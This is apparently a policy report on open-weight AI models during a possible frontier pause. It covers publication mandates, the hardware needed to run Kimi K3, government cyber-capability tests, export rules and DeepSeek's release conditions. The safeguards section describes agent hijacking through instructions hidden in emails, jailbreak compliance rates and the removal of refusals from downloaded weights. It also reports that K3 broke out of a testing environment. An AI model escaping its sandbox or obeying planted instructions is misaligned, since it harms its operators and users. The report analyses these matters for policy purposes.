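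Gold thinks the usual regulations protect the companies they are meant to slow. He argues that only frontier laboratories understand the technology well enough to help write rules on evaluators or computing thresholds. Each incident then adds another rule, and large companies can afford the lawyers. A duty to publish would leave little to interpret, and he says there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

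He does not explain why the law would slow frontier development, but the incentive is easy to infer. A laboratory spends heavily to train a model before earning anything from it, then recovers the money by charging more than the model costs to run. It can do this only while customers have no equally good alternative. If it must publish the weights on release day, every cloud company can offer the same model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute describes for Chinese models. The laboratory then has little income to pay for the next model, and investors have less reason to fund it.

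The effect depends on the margin a company earns each month, m, and on the number of months before rivals match its model, t. Ignoring other income, the largest training budget worth paying is

F = m × t.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month above running costs and rivals take six months to catch up. It can justify spending $6 billion, but only $1 billion if publication lets other hosts match it after one month. These numbers are invented. On the Institute for Progress's estimates, each halving of computing power delays progress by a little over three months, so a sixfold cut would delay it by about eight months. Progress would stay slower after that one-time delay only if budgets also grew more slowly.

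The exemption for internal models is the law's main weakness. A company could train a strong model, keep it private, and use it to write software or design drugs to sell. It could also use the model to build its successor, the process Amodei most wants to slow. Private contracts with selected customers might not count as an offer to the public either, so companies would have a reason to sell their best models that way. They would release fewer strong models to the public, but their private models would keep improving.

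Followers would also benefit. Chinese developers, who now have to get around American companies' defences against distillation, could download the whole model and continue training it. American companies' lead would shrink to the gap between their internal models and their latest public release. If a pause can last only as long as the lead, the law would make a later pause much shorter.

Gold could answer that followers would have little money to go further, because they would face the same low prices. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek are partial evidence against this. They publish their best models and keep training larger ones, though on much smaller budgets than the American leaders, which suggests that publication limits spending without stopping it.

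Not all the money for frontier models comes from sales. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), which could pay for a great deal of training before low margins forced it to stop. Governments could also replace lost revenue. The Manhattan Institute says that China's position in open-weight AI rests partly on state subsidies. If American officials saw their companies slow down while subsidised Chinese ones continued, they might fund a frontier model for military use. A laboratory funded this way would not need to recover its costs from customers, so Gold's law would not slow it, and a government would hold the strongest model. Nothing in the present debate shows that Washington plans this, and it is most likely if officials believe they are losing a race.

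The law would probably slow companies that depend on selling access to models. It could substitute for a pause only if governments and rich investors did not fund the development that customers no longer paid for.

### Regular American open releases

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a think-tank in New York, want American companies to publish more for the opposite reason, hoping it will help the United States win. American open releases are voluntary and occasional, they write, so developers who need to plan ahead build on Chinese models. The leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

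The paper proposes giving frontier companies an antitrust safe harbour in exchange for open releases. The companies want this legal protection, which would cover cooperation that competition law might otherwise forbid, so that they can work together on security threats and against theft of their models. A company that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation requirement is stricter than current practice. In August, the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

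The same legal problem affects pacing. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement among laboratories to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Congress could therefore create a safe harbour for pacing and attach the Manhattan Institute's condition, which would require participants in the slowdown to publish. The institute designed its own safe harbour for cooperation on security.

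Customers who wanted a cheap model could then choose an American one that had been through known security tests, which would address one of the main pressures on a pause. In an American government evaluation in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4, and OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Users would probably switch if the American model were good enough, since people adopt the best models regardless of origin unless trade barriers stop them, according to a Brookings article. However, most of the revenue would go to the companies that host the models, so participants would still lose income.

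A release schedule designed for normal progress would also work differently during a halt. Suppose a company publishes an open version of each model a year after the closed one. While the frontier moves, its open models stay a year behind. If the company stops training, it will have published its best model within twelve months. Chinese models might reach that level sooner, perhaps after about seven months. The proposed schedule is meant to let American releases beat Chinese ones, so the release date would have to be earlier.

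Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that the range of suitable models is narrow, because each must be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to its developer's intellectual property. A halt would narrow that range further, because a model would have to be stronger to compete as outside models improved. If the evaluators refused a release because the model was dangerous, users would turn to an outside model that might be just as dangerous and that nobody had tested. Participants would have to choose between publishing models up to the paused level and giving up the open market. Under a slowdown the range would narrow more gradually, but each American release would still give outside developers a better model to build on.

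### Limiting training and leaving publication free

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues for stopping frontier development without restricting open weights. Its author, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the main danger is that recursive self-improvement will produce an AI that nobody can contain. He writes that current open-weight models cannot carry out such self-improvement because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power for the research. The leading companies' internal models are far ahead, and he believes the gap is probably widening. He therefore wants governments to force those companies to stop.

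A pause built on this view would limit training, let companies publish whatever they had legally trained, and use public money to protect people from misuse. It would avoid a fight over open source, which might win the support of some of the letter's signatories. It would also let researchers and poorer countries keep the models they use now. The training limits would have to cover outside developers too, or at least restrict their supply of chips, because danielms' claim is about today's open models and may not hold for those that would appear after a year's halt.

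Spending on defence would have to start early. If the leading developers stopped and outside models took about seven months to catch up, participants in the pause would have those months to let software maintainers find and repair flaws with the best models, before attackers had models just as good. The industry letter asks governments for computing power, shared data and evaluation tools, which would help open-model developers more directly than they would help a hospital with old software. A defence budget would also have to pay for people to install the patches.

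Biological defences would take much longer than seven months to build, so leaving publication unrestricted would be safest if governments limited training before any developer had a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. If a company already had such a model, governments that followed this view strictly would have no rule to stop the company from publishing the weights.

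## What a released model gives to those who download it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Who gains its capabilities depends on what hardware the model needs, whether someone else will host it, and how much a smaller model can do.

### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

The main obstacle to running K3 is memory. Accelerators, the chips that run AI models, are fast only when the weights fit in their own memory. Moonshot published most of K3's weights at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter and kept some parts in a more precise format, so the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. The chips must also hold a running record of the text each user has sent and received, so Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud-computing vendor, recommends roughly two terabytes or more in total.

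This table works out how many Nvidia chips that takes, given that suppliers usually sell them in servers of eight.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 2 TB | Chips in full servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 25 | 32 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 11 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 |

Nvidia lists only its Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, as supported hardware for K3, so the H100 row is only a calculation. At 2025 prices, 32 H100s would have cost about $1 million. One server with eight B300s probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, says that such a server can run the model but is too expensive for many teams to buy. Renting is much cheaper for a short project. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use.

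Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving customers, according to Yotta Labs. At the same assumed price, those would cost about $230,000 a month. A company needs that many to answer many people at once, but a group that wants the model only for itself can run it on one server if it accepts shorter texts and fewer simultaneous requests.

A home computer could store K3 on a disk and read in the parts it needs, but this would be impractically slow. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and these change from token to token. At half a byte each, they take up 52 gigabytes. A fast home drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take more than seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. One million tokens would take 86 days, and AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at one of its cyberattack tests.

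### Hosted copies and smaller models

Most people who use K3 pay a company that hosts the model and charges by the token, rather than downloading it themselves. Through these companies, the release reaches almost everyone with an internet connection. The host can see requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. A company hosting K3 could do the same if it monitored requests, but a banned customer could move to a less careful host or run K3 on a rented server.

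Even lawful use is hard to follow. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A government trying to learn how far a dangerous model had spread would probably get the most information from the hosts and much less from businesses that run their own copies.

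Users can also compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Moderate compression does little damage. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model at eight bits per parameter instead of the full sixteen and still reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests. K3 can't be compressed as much because Moonshot trained it to work at four bits and published it that way. Cutting it to two bits would probably make its answers noticeably worse, and it would still take up about 0.7 terabytes, more than twenty times the memory of a top gaming card.

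Small models are more practical for home use. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers of small models may tune them to the benchmarks. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, fits this pattern. CAISI (2026) scored it at 749 on its scale of ability, close to the 800 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had found level with GPT-5, OpenAI's eight-month-old flagship. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so this shows only that a lower-priced model can catch up with a flagship in about eight months.

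If Epoch's estimate still holds, a gaming card will be able to run models with some of the abilities that now need a rented server within about a year. This is more likely for skills such as writing code than for broad factual knowledge, because a small model has fewer parameters to store facts in.

### How capable the published models are

Governments have tested Chinese open-weight models mostly for cyberattack skills. In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, with closed models on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need a specialist with ten or more years of experience. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and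 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model might get stuck through poor planning even if it has the hacking skill.

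AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together and reported on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in six and seven of ten attempts. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it can turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the top American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

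The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a security team would be harder to attack. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the evaluators could run only a few tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber skill is less certain than those for other models.

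An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a GLM-5.2 run of 100 million tokens costs about $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000, though K3 probably costs more. Against a real target, early failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to work. Cheap repeated attempts are therefore more useful for attacking many poorly defended organisations than for breaking into one bank.

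The next release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, did not share K3's weakness at turning flaws into attacks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4 percent. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview in its own version of the test, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Anthropic's tests also found the models close, with GLM-5.3 developing working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article cites an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems in cyber tasks by about four months.

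GLM-5.3 was much further behind in running a long operation. Irregular, a security research firm, gave it 13 scenarios that each required several dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and somewhat different assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular also examined tests of finding flaws in open-source code, and found that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs. High scores on published flaws may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find new ones. It can find some, though. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities, many of which engineers had missed for years, in 269 major software projects.

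By the autumn, people could probably download part of the dangerous capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person might get almost as much help writing an attack from GLM-5.3 as from Mythos, but would have to do more of the planning and recovery from mistakes. Defenders who had used Mythos to look for flaws had a few months' head start.

Open models look even better in some private tests. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with planted flaws and ran its system of four cooperating agents on each of seven models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run. None of the five closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did better than GLM-5.3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek's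 model and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed ones. These costs exclude the search for possible weaknesses that preceded the agents' work, and the test did not include an Anthropic model. It covered web applications of moderate size, where the agents' software may matter more than the model's ability to plan a long attack.

The gap is larger on general ability, particularly in tests that developers cannot see in advance. In May 2026 CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. Its scale works like the rating system in chess, with a score for each task's difficulty as well as each model's ability. If a is the model's score and d the task's, the chance of success is

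p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

On a task of difficulty 800, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent of the time. On a task of difficulty 1,260, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 7 percent. Users might hardly notice the difference in ordinary programming, but they would notice it constantly on the hardest problems.

GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by more on a private test than on a public one. It scored 75 percent on a public test of fixing software bugs, six points below GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

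### Safeguards that the user controls

Tests of safeguards measure how a model behaves as its developer released it. The most widely quoted figures are now old. They come from September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and leaked users' login details.

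CAISI tested GLM-5.2 nine months later and found it much better protected. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked, though automated attacks tailored to the model eventually had some success. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on given software without stating a criminal purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct, so they are weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

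A better-behaved model protects against casual misuse and makes hosted copies safer. It protects much less against someone who has the weights and can remove the refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Protection against hijacking is more likely to last, because neither a criminal nor a company that downloads a model for its own staff wants to remove it.

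For their capability tests, CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards on American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right way to find out what the models can do, but criminals who sign up as ordinary customers get the filtered version. They must choose between a stronger closed model that refuses part of the work and a weaker open model that does everything it can. For them, the closed model's advantage is smaller than the tests indicate, and the open model may work better for some tasks.

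Criminals already use open models. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. Missing skills are harder to restore than refusals are to remove, because the user must supply data and training. The difficulty depends on how thoroughly the developer removed the skills. K3 and GLM-5.3 are still available without such reductions.

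A downloaded model may also do things that its user did not intend. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did not try to enter other companies' websites. If downloaded copies did the same, each operator would have to notice and shut down their own copy.

### What further training can add

Developers regularly publish models built on someone else's weights. AI Singapore, a national programme, based a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and a university in Abu Dhabi used an older Qwen model for its reasoning system K2 Think. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions on which it had followed Chinese censorship. Perplexity's change was harmless, but it shows that a company can alter what a large model will discuss without having helped train it.

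The computation for such projects is easy to estimate. Each token in the training data takes about six operations per active parameter, two for running the model on the text and four for working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 32 billion parameters trained further on 100 billion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^11 ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the developers of a large national language project would have to report it and get approval, but it would use about 2 × 10^22 operations, only about a fifth of the computation allowed for post-training. Teaching the same model a narrow skill with one billion tokens would take a hundredth as much, or about 2 × 10^20 operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without declaration under the draft, could finish that in about three hours. A threshold on computation would miss nearly all such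 narrow training.

A hardware limit restricts further training more effectively when the model is very large. K3 activates few parameters per token, so under the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 operations, a group could train it on about 16 billion more tokens without reporting it. But K3 is too large to run in the fast memory of an undeclared cluster, and training needs much more memory than running. A group that wanted to retrain K3 at a practical speed would therefore have to use a declared cluster or hide a large one.

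Reinforcement learning also uses computation to generate the attempts from which the model learns. Suppose a group trained K3 on attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and generating a token took two operations per active parameter. Generating and learning together would then take eight operations per active parameter, or about 8 × 10^11 per token, so 10^22 operations would be enough for about 600,000 attempts. That could probably improve one well-defined skill for which a computer can check success, such as solving a certain kind of programming problem, but it is unlikely to make K3 much better overall. A skill is harder to train when checking an attempt takes a laboratory or a human expert, which is one reason further training may help attackers more with software than with biology.

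Better software around a model, such as A Security's four cooperating agents, can also improve its results without further training. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly because it did not look for the best setup for each one.

### Who gains most

Governments with many chips but no frontier developer of their own gain the most. With 10,000 B300s, a state could run about 1,250 copies of K3, each on its own server, without sending secrets abroad. It could also train the model on its own languages and intelligence files. The United States and China gain much less because they already have access to models at least as good. Governments with few chips could use hosted copies for ordinary work, but they would have to trust the host with any sensitive material they sent.

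Businesses probably gain the most money. The House Homeland Security Committee lists cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models. AISI calculated that, at the developers' own prices, tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 on Opus 4.5 and $0.28 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI found that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test. Businesses also do not always choose the strongest model. CAISI judged Moonshot's K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but a month after release its downloads were far below those of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

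Skilled criminals are a much smaller group, but publication gives them something they cannot easily buy, a capable model that no provider monitors. An established ransomware gang can afford a rented server at $40 an hour. It also knows how to break into a network, whereas the models in AISI's simulation were given that access. Some security experts expect less skilled criminals to gain too, but they would mostly depend on careless hosts, services sold by skilled criminals, or small models they can run themselves. None of the tests described here measured how much more damage either group does with such a model than without one.

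Ordinary people benefit from cheap hosted models and gain almost nothing by downloading K3. For biology, a user's skill may matter more than their hardware. A trained biologist who meant harm might need only a few hundred answers from a model, which would cost very little on a rented server. The published results include no accuracy test for these models, so they don't show whether the answers would be good enough.

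The number of people who can run a powerful model could grow during a pause, because outside developers could keep making models at the paused level smaller and cheaper to run without passing the frontier. If a published model needed a server with eight B300 GPUs and a later, equally capable one fitted on a gaming card, that capability would spread from thousands of organisations to millions of people.

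## Whether China would restrict releases by its own firms

Chinese companies publish most of the strong models that people could shrink in this way, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on whether Beijing lets them continue. Beijing has the power to stop them. Webster (2026), who edits Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. As of early December 2026, China still has no law against publishing weights, but two ministries have drafted export rules that cover them, and DeepSeek has set conditions for its own releases.

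### Why openness suits Beijing

Free models spread Chinese technology faster than paid ones could. American companies on OpenRouter got 1.2 percent of their tokens from Chinese models in December 2024 and 58 percent in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. Some Chinese scholars hope this will also give China influence over rules. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

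The new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives this effort a formal institution. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries before Washington offered an alternative. Unlike the bank's borrowers, who have to wait for loans, WAICO's members can already download the models. The Straits Times reports that in August the State Department drafted, but had not sent, a letter warning 35 governments that they could not join both WAICO and an American-led AI coalition. If Beijing closed its best models now, it would weaken its offer to those governments.

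Openness also helps China cope with scarce chips. Its companies have far less computing power than the leading American companies, but when they publish a model, developers around the world improve it at their own expense. Chinese laboratories build on each other's releases instead of repeating the work. Chipmakers such as Huawei can adapt their hardware and software directly to a public model, which makes it easier to run without Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that Chinese products were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, its programming platform, though he admitted that Chinese factories could not yet make enough chips.

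Cheung and Wang add a security motive. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut it off. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but it is a weak reason to let foreigners download them too, because the government could keep this benefit while allowing only domestic release.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), of the Indian think-tank Takshashila, add in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that free models lower the prices American laboratories can charge, and so reduce the money they have for research. They count five separate reasons for China's openness and conclude that it would survive the loss of any one of them. Most of these reasons, though, are strongest while China is behind.

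### What the companies want

In March 2024, before Moonshot published its models, its founder Yang Zhilin argued that it would probably be irrational to give away a leading model and that laggards were the ones likely to do it. In August 2025, after Moonshot published K2, he described openness as a mixture of belief and strategy, and gave the example of a start-up that could train a legal agent on top of K2. If American companies paused and Moonshot overtook them, then by Yang's earlier argument it would have less reason to publish.

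Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said that publishing models brings attention a company can later turn into paid business. He also said Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to release open models to enter the US market.

Another common explanation is that Chinese companies publish because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues reject it because Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and has published the most, while smaller companies often tried to charge for access first. The shortage probably matters to start-ups such as Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers to K3.

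Alibaba has switched several times between publishing its top models and keeping them closed. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and in January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted income from hosted access. It then offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since a cloud company can sell other services to customers who come for the model. With Qwen3.8 Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. In November it again kept its newest flagship closed.

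Large companies may stop publishing their best models without an order from Beijing, so the draft export rules don't necessarily mean the state was behind that last change. Alibaba had already closed flagships twice for what look like business reasons, and ByteDance, which has plenty of customers of its own, also keeps its Doubao models closed. The strongest open weights now come mainly from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have less to gain from staying closed.

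### Speeches, reported meetings and scholars' proposals

In his speech at the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many people took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster reads the speech as telling officials to pursue both development and security, without saying which should take priority when they conflict. Openness was one of four views on AI that Xi set out. In another, he asked countries to strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014, and the country's rules on generative AI do the same. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan that officials wrote before large language models existed.

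More specific signals came from the Commerce Ministry. According to Cheung and Wang, Reuters reported in July that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Two weeks later, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, the Financial Times reported that the talks covered whether foreigners should still be able to download weights freely. These were press accounts of private meetings, but the ministry's later draft makes them more credible.

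Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules than the government has. In May, the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within a tightly controlled group. Hosting the roundtable does not make the scheme the court's policy, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public.

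Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters people could use to find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the second condition would already cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai and its partners used to find more than 2,000 vulnerabilities. China could not adopt that condition without giving up most of its strong open-weight models.

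### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a model that crossed any of three thresholds.

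| Line in the draft | Chinese models above it in late October |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None (the largest used about 2 × 10^25) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 |
| Global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is the one that matters now, because Chinese models have many parameters but use few at a time, which keeps their training compute low. Future flagship models will routinely exceed it. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a company could design a model to stay just below the threshold.

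The exemptions would remove most of these restrictions for open-weight developers. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that the controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain, and that open-sourcing a restricted technology could qualify for "automatic authorization". Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson said such exports could proceed on registration. Under the current draft, Moonshot could probably publish a successor to K3 after registering the export.

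The draft is stricter about tools for attack. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not get one for a banned tool. It is unclear whether a general model that can write such code would count as a banned tool. It is also unclear how the ban fits with the public-domain exemption, since a company that published a banned tool could argue that publishing it had made it public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also encourages companies to rush out large models before the rules become final.

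Only a registration duty is in force. The expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registering is different from obtaining a licence and that the government's aim is to learn what companies export and prevent risks. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to a state-media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, while the draft controls were under review. As the largest open-weight model, it must have at least K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold.

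The draft would nevertheless give Beijing a regular way to learn about strong releases in advance, which it has lacked. If officials became worried, they could presumably stop granting automatic licences without a new law. The draft also gives companies a small incentive to keep their models closed, because they would need no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through a hosted service.

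### DeepSeek's conditions

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks, the clearest sign yet that a leading Chinese open-weight company might hold a model back. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate assessments for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test a model the way downloaders would run it, without the filters that protect its hosted service.

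In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones. If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety tests. If it matches or beats that model but is behind the best closed models, DeepSeek must do further analysis and reduce the risks. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek may publish it only with documented evidence that it stays safely below the company's red lines. An ethics committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own teams must approve releases at the two higher levels, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

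During a pause, this policy would become stricter even if its wording stayed the same. DeepSeek's newest model usually falls short of the frontier while American companies keep improving theirs. If those companies stopped, DeepSeek would eventually catch up, and the policy's strictest condition would then apply to each new DeepSeek flagship.

The comparison with other open-weight models can instead loosen restrictions. Suppose a DeepSeek model has to wait for approval because it beats every open-weight rival at cyberattacks. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest level and needs only ordinary tests. This is reasonable for one company, because its release would add little to a danger that already exists. But if several companies adopted the same policy, each release would lower the requirements for the next.

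DeepSeek also judges its own evidence, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Still, the policy is a large change from common practice. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them.

### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster considers three dangers that might lead to a crackdown. One is that dissidents might use open models to organise against the Communist Party. He thinks this is unlikely to trigger one, because people in China need verified identities to get online and to use the platforms that reach large audiences. A dissident could use an uncensored model to write leaflets but would still have to distribute them under surveillance. He also notes that developers build some political controls into the weights. This safeguard is weaker,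 since Perplexity trained the controls out of R1, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

Webster finds cyberattacks a more plausible trigger for restrictions. A published model as capable as Mythos could help criminals or hostile groups attack Chinese systems, and if someone used a Chinese model to cause a disaster abroad, China might be blamed as it was over Covid. But he argues that China is already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a better model would change the kind of threat it faces more than the size of the threat. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos also took skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. The release would matter most to a group that had the skill, the hardware and the wish to attack China, and lacked only a better open model. Webster isn't sure such a group exists. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people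 have the hardware to threaten China and that the United States already has stronger models. The point about hardware will weaken as capable models become smaller.

Evidence since Webster wrote in August favours the cyber trigger. The ministry justified its October draft by citing the danger that non-state actors or malicious groups might obtain AI tools for attacks, and Tencent and Moonshot released their next models with reduced offensive skills. So far, though, officials and companies have targeted particular abilities and have not stopped open releases. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good compromise but that no method could eliminate the risk.

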